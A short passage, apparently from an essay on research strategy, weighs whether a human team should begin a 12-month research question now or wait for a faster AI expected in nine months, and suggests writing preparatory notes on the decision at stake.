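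For an individual researcher, much depends on when the answer is needed. Suppose a question would take a human team 12 months, and an AI available in nine months could answer it in one. The AI would finish in month ten, two months before the team. The team should still start now if its early findings would help with a decision in month six, or if the AI has a good chance of being late. Otherwise, the team could spend a few weeks writing down which decision depends on the question, which options people have already considered, and what a good answer would have to explain. These notes would help the person or AI that does the rest of the work.
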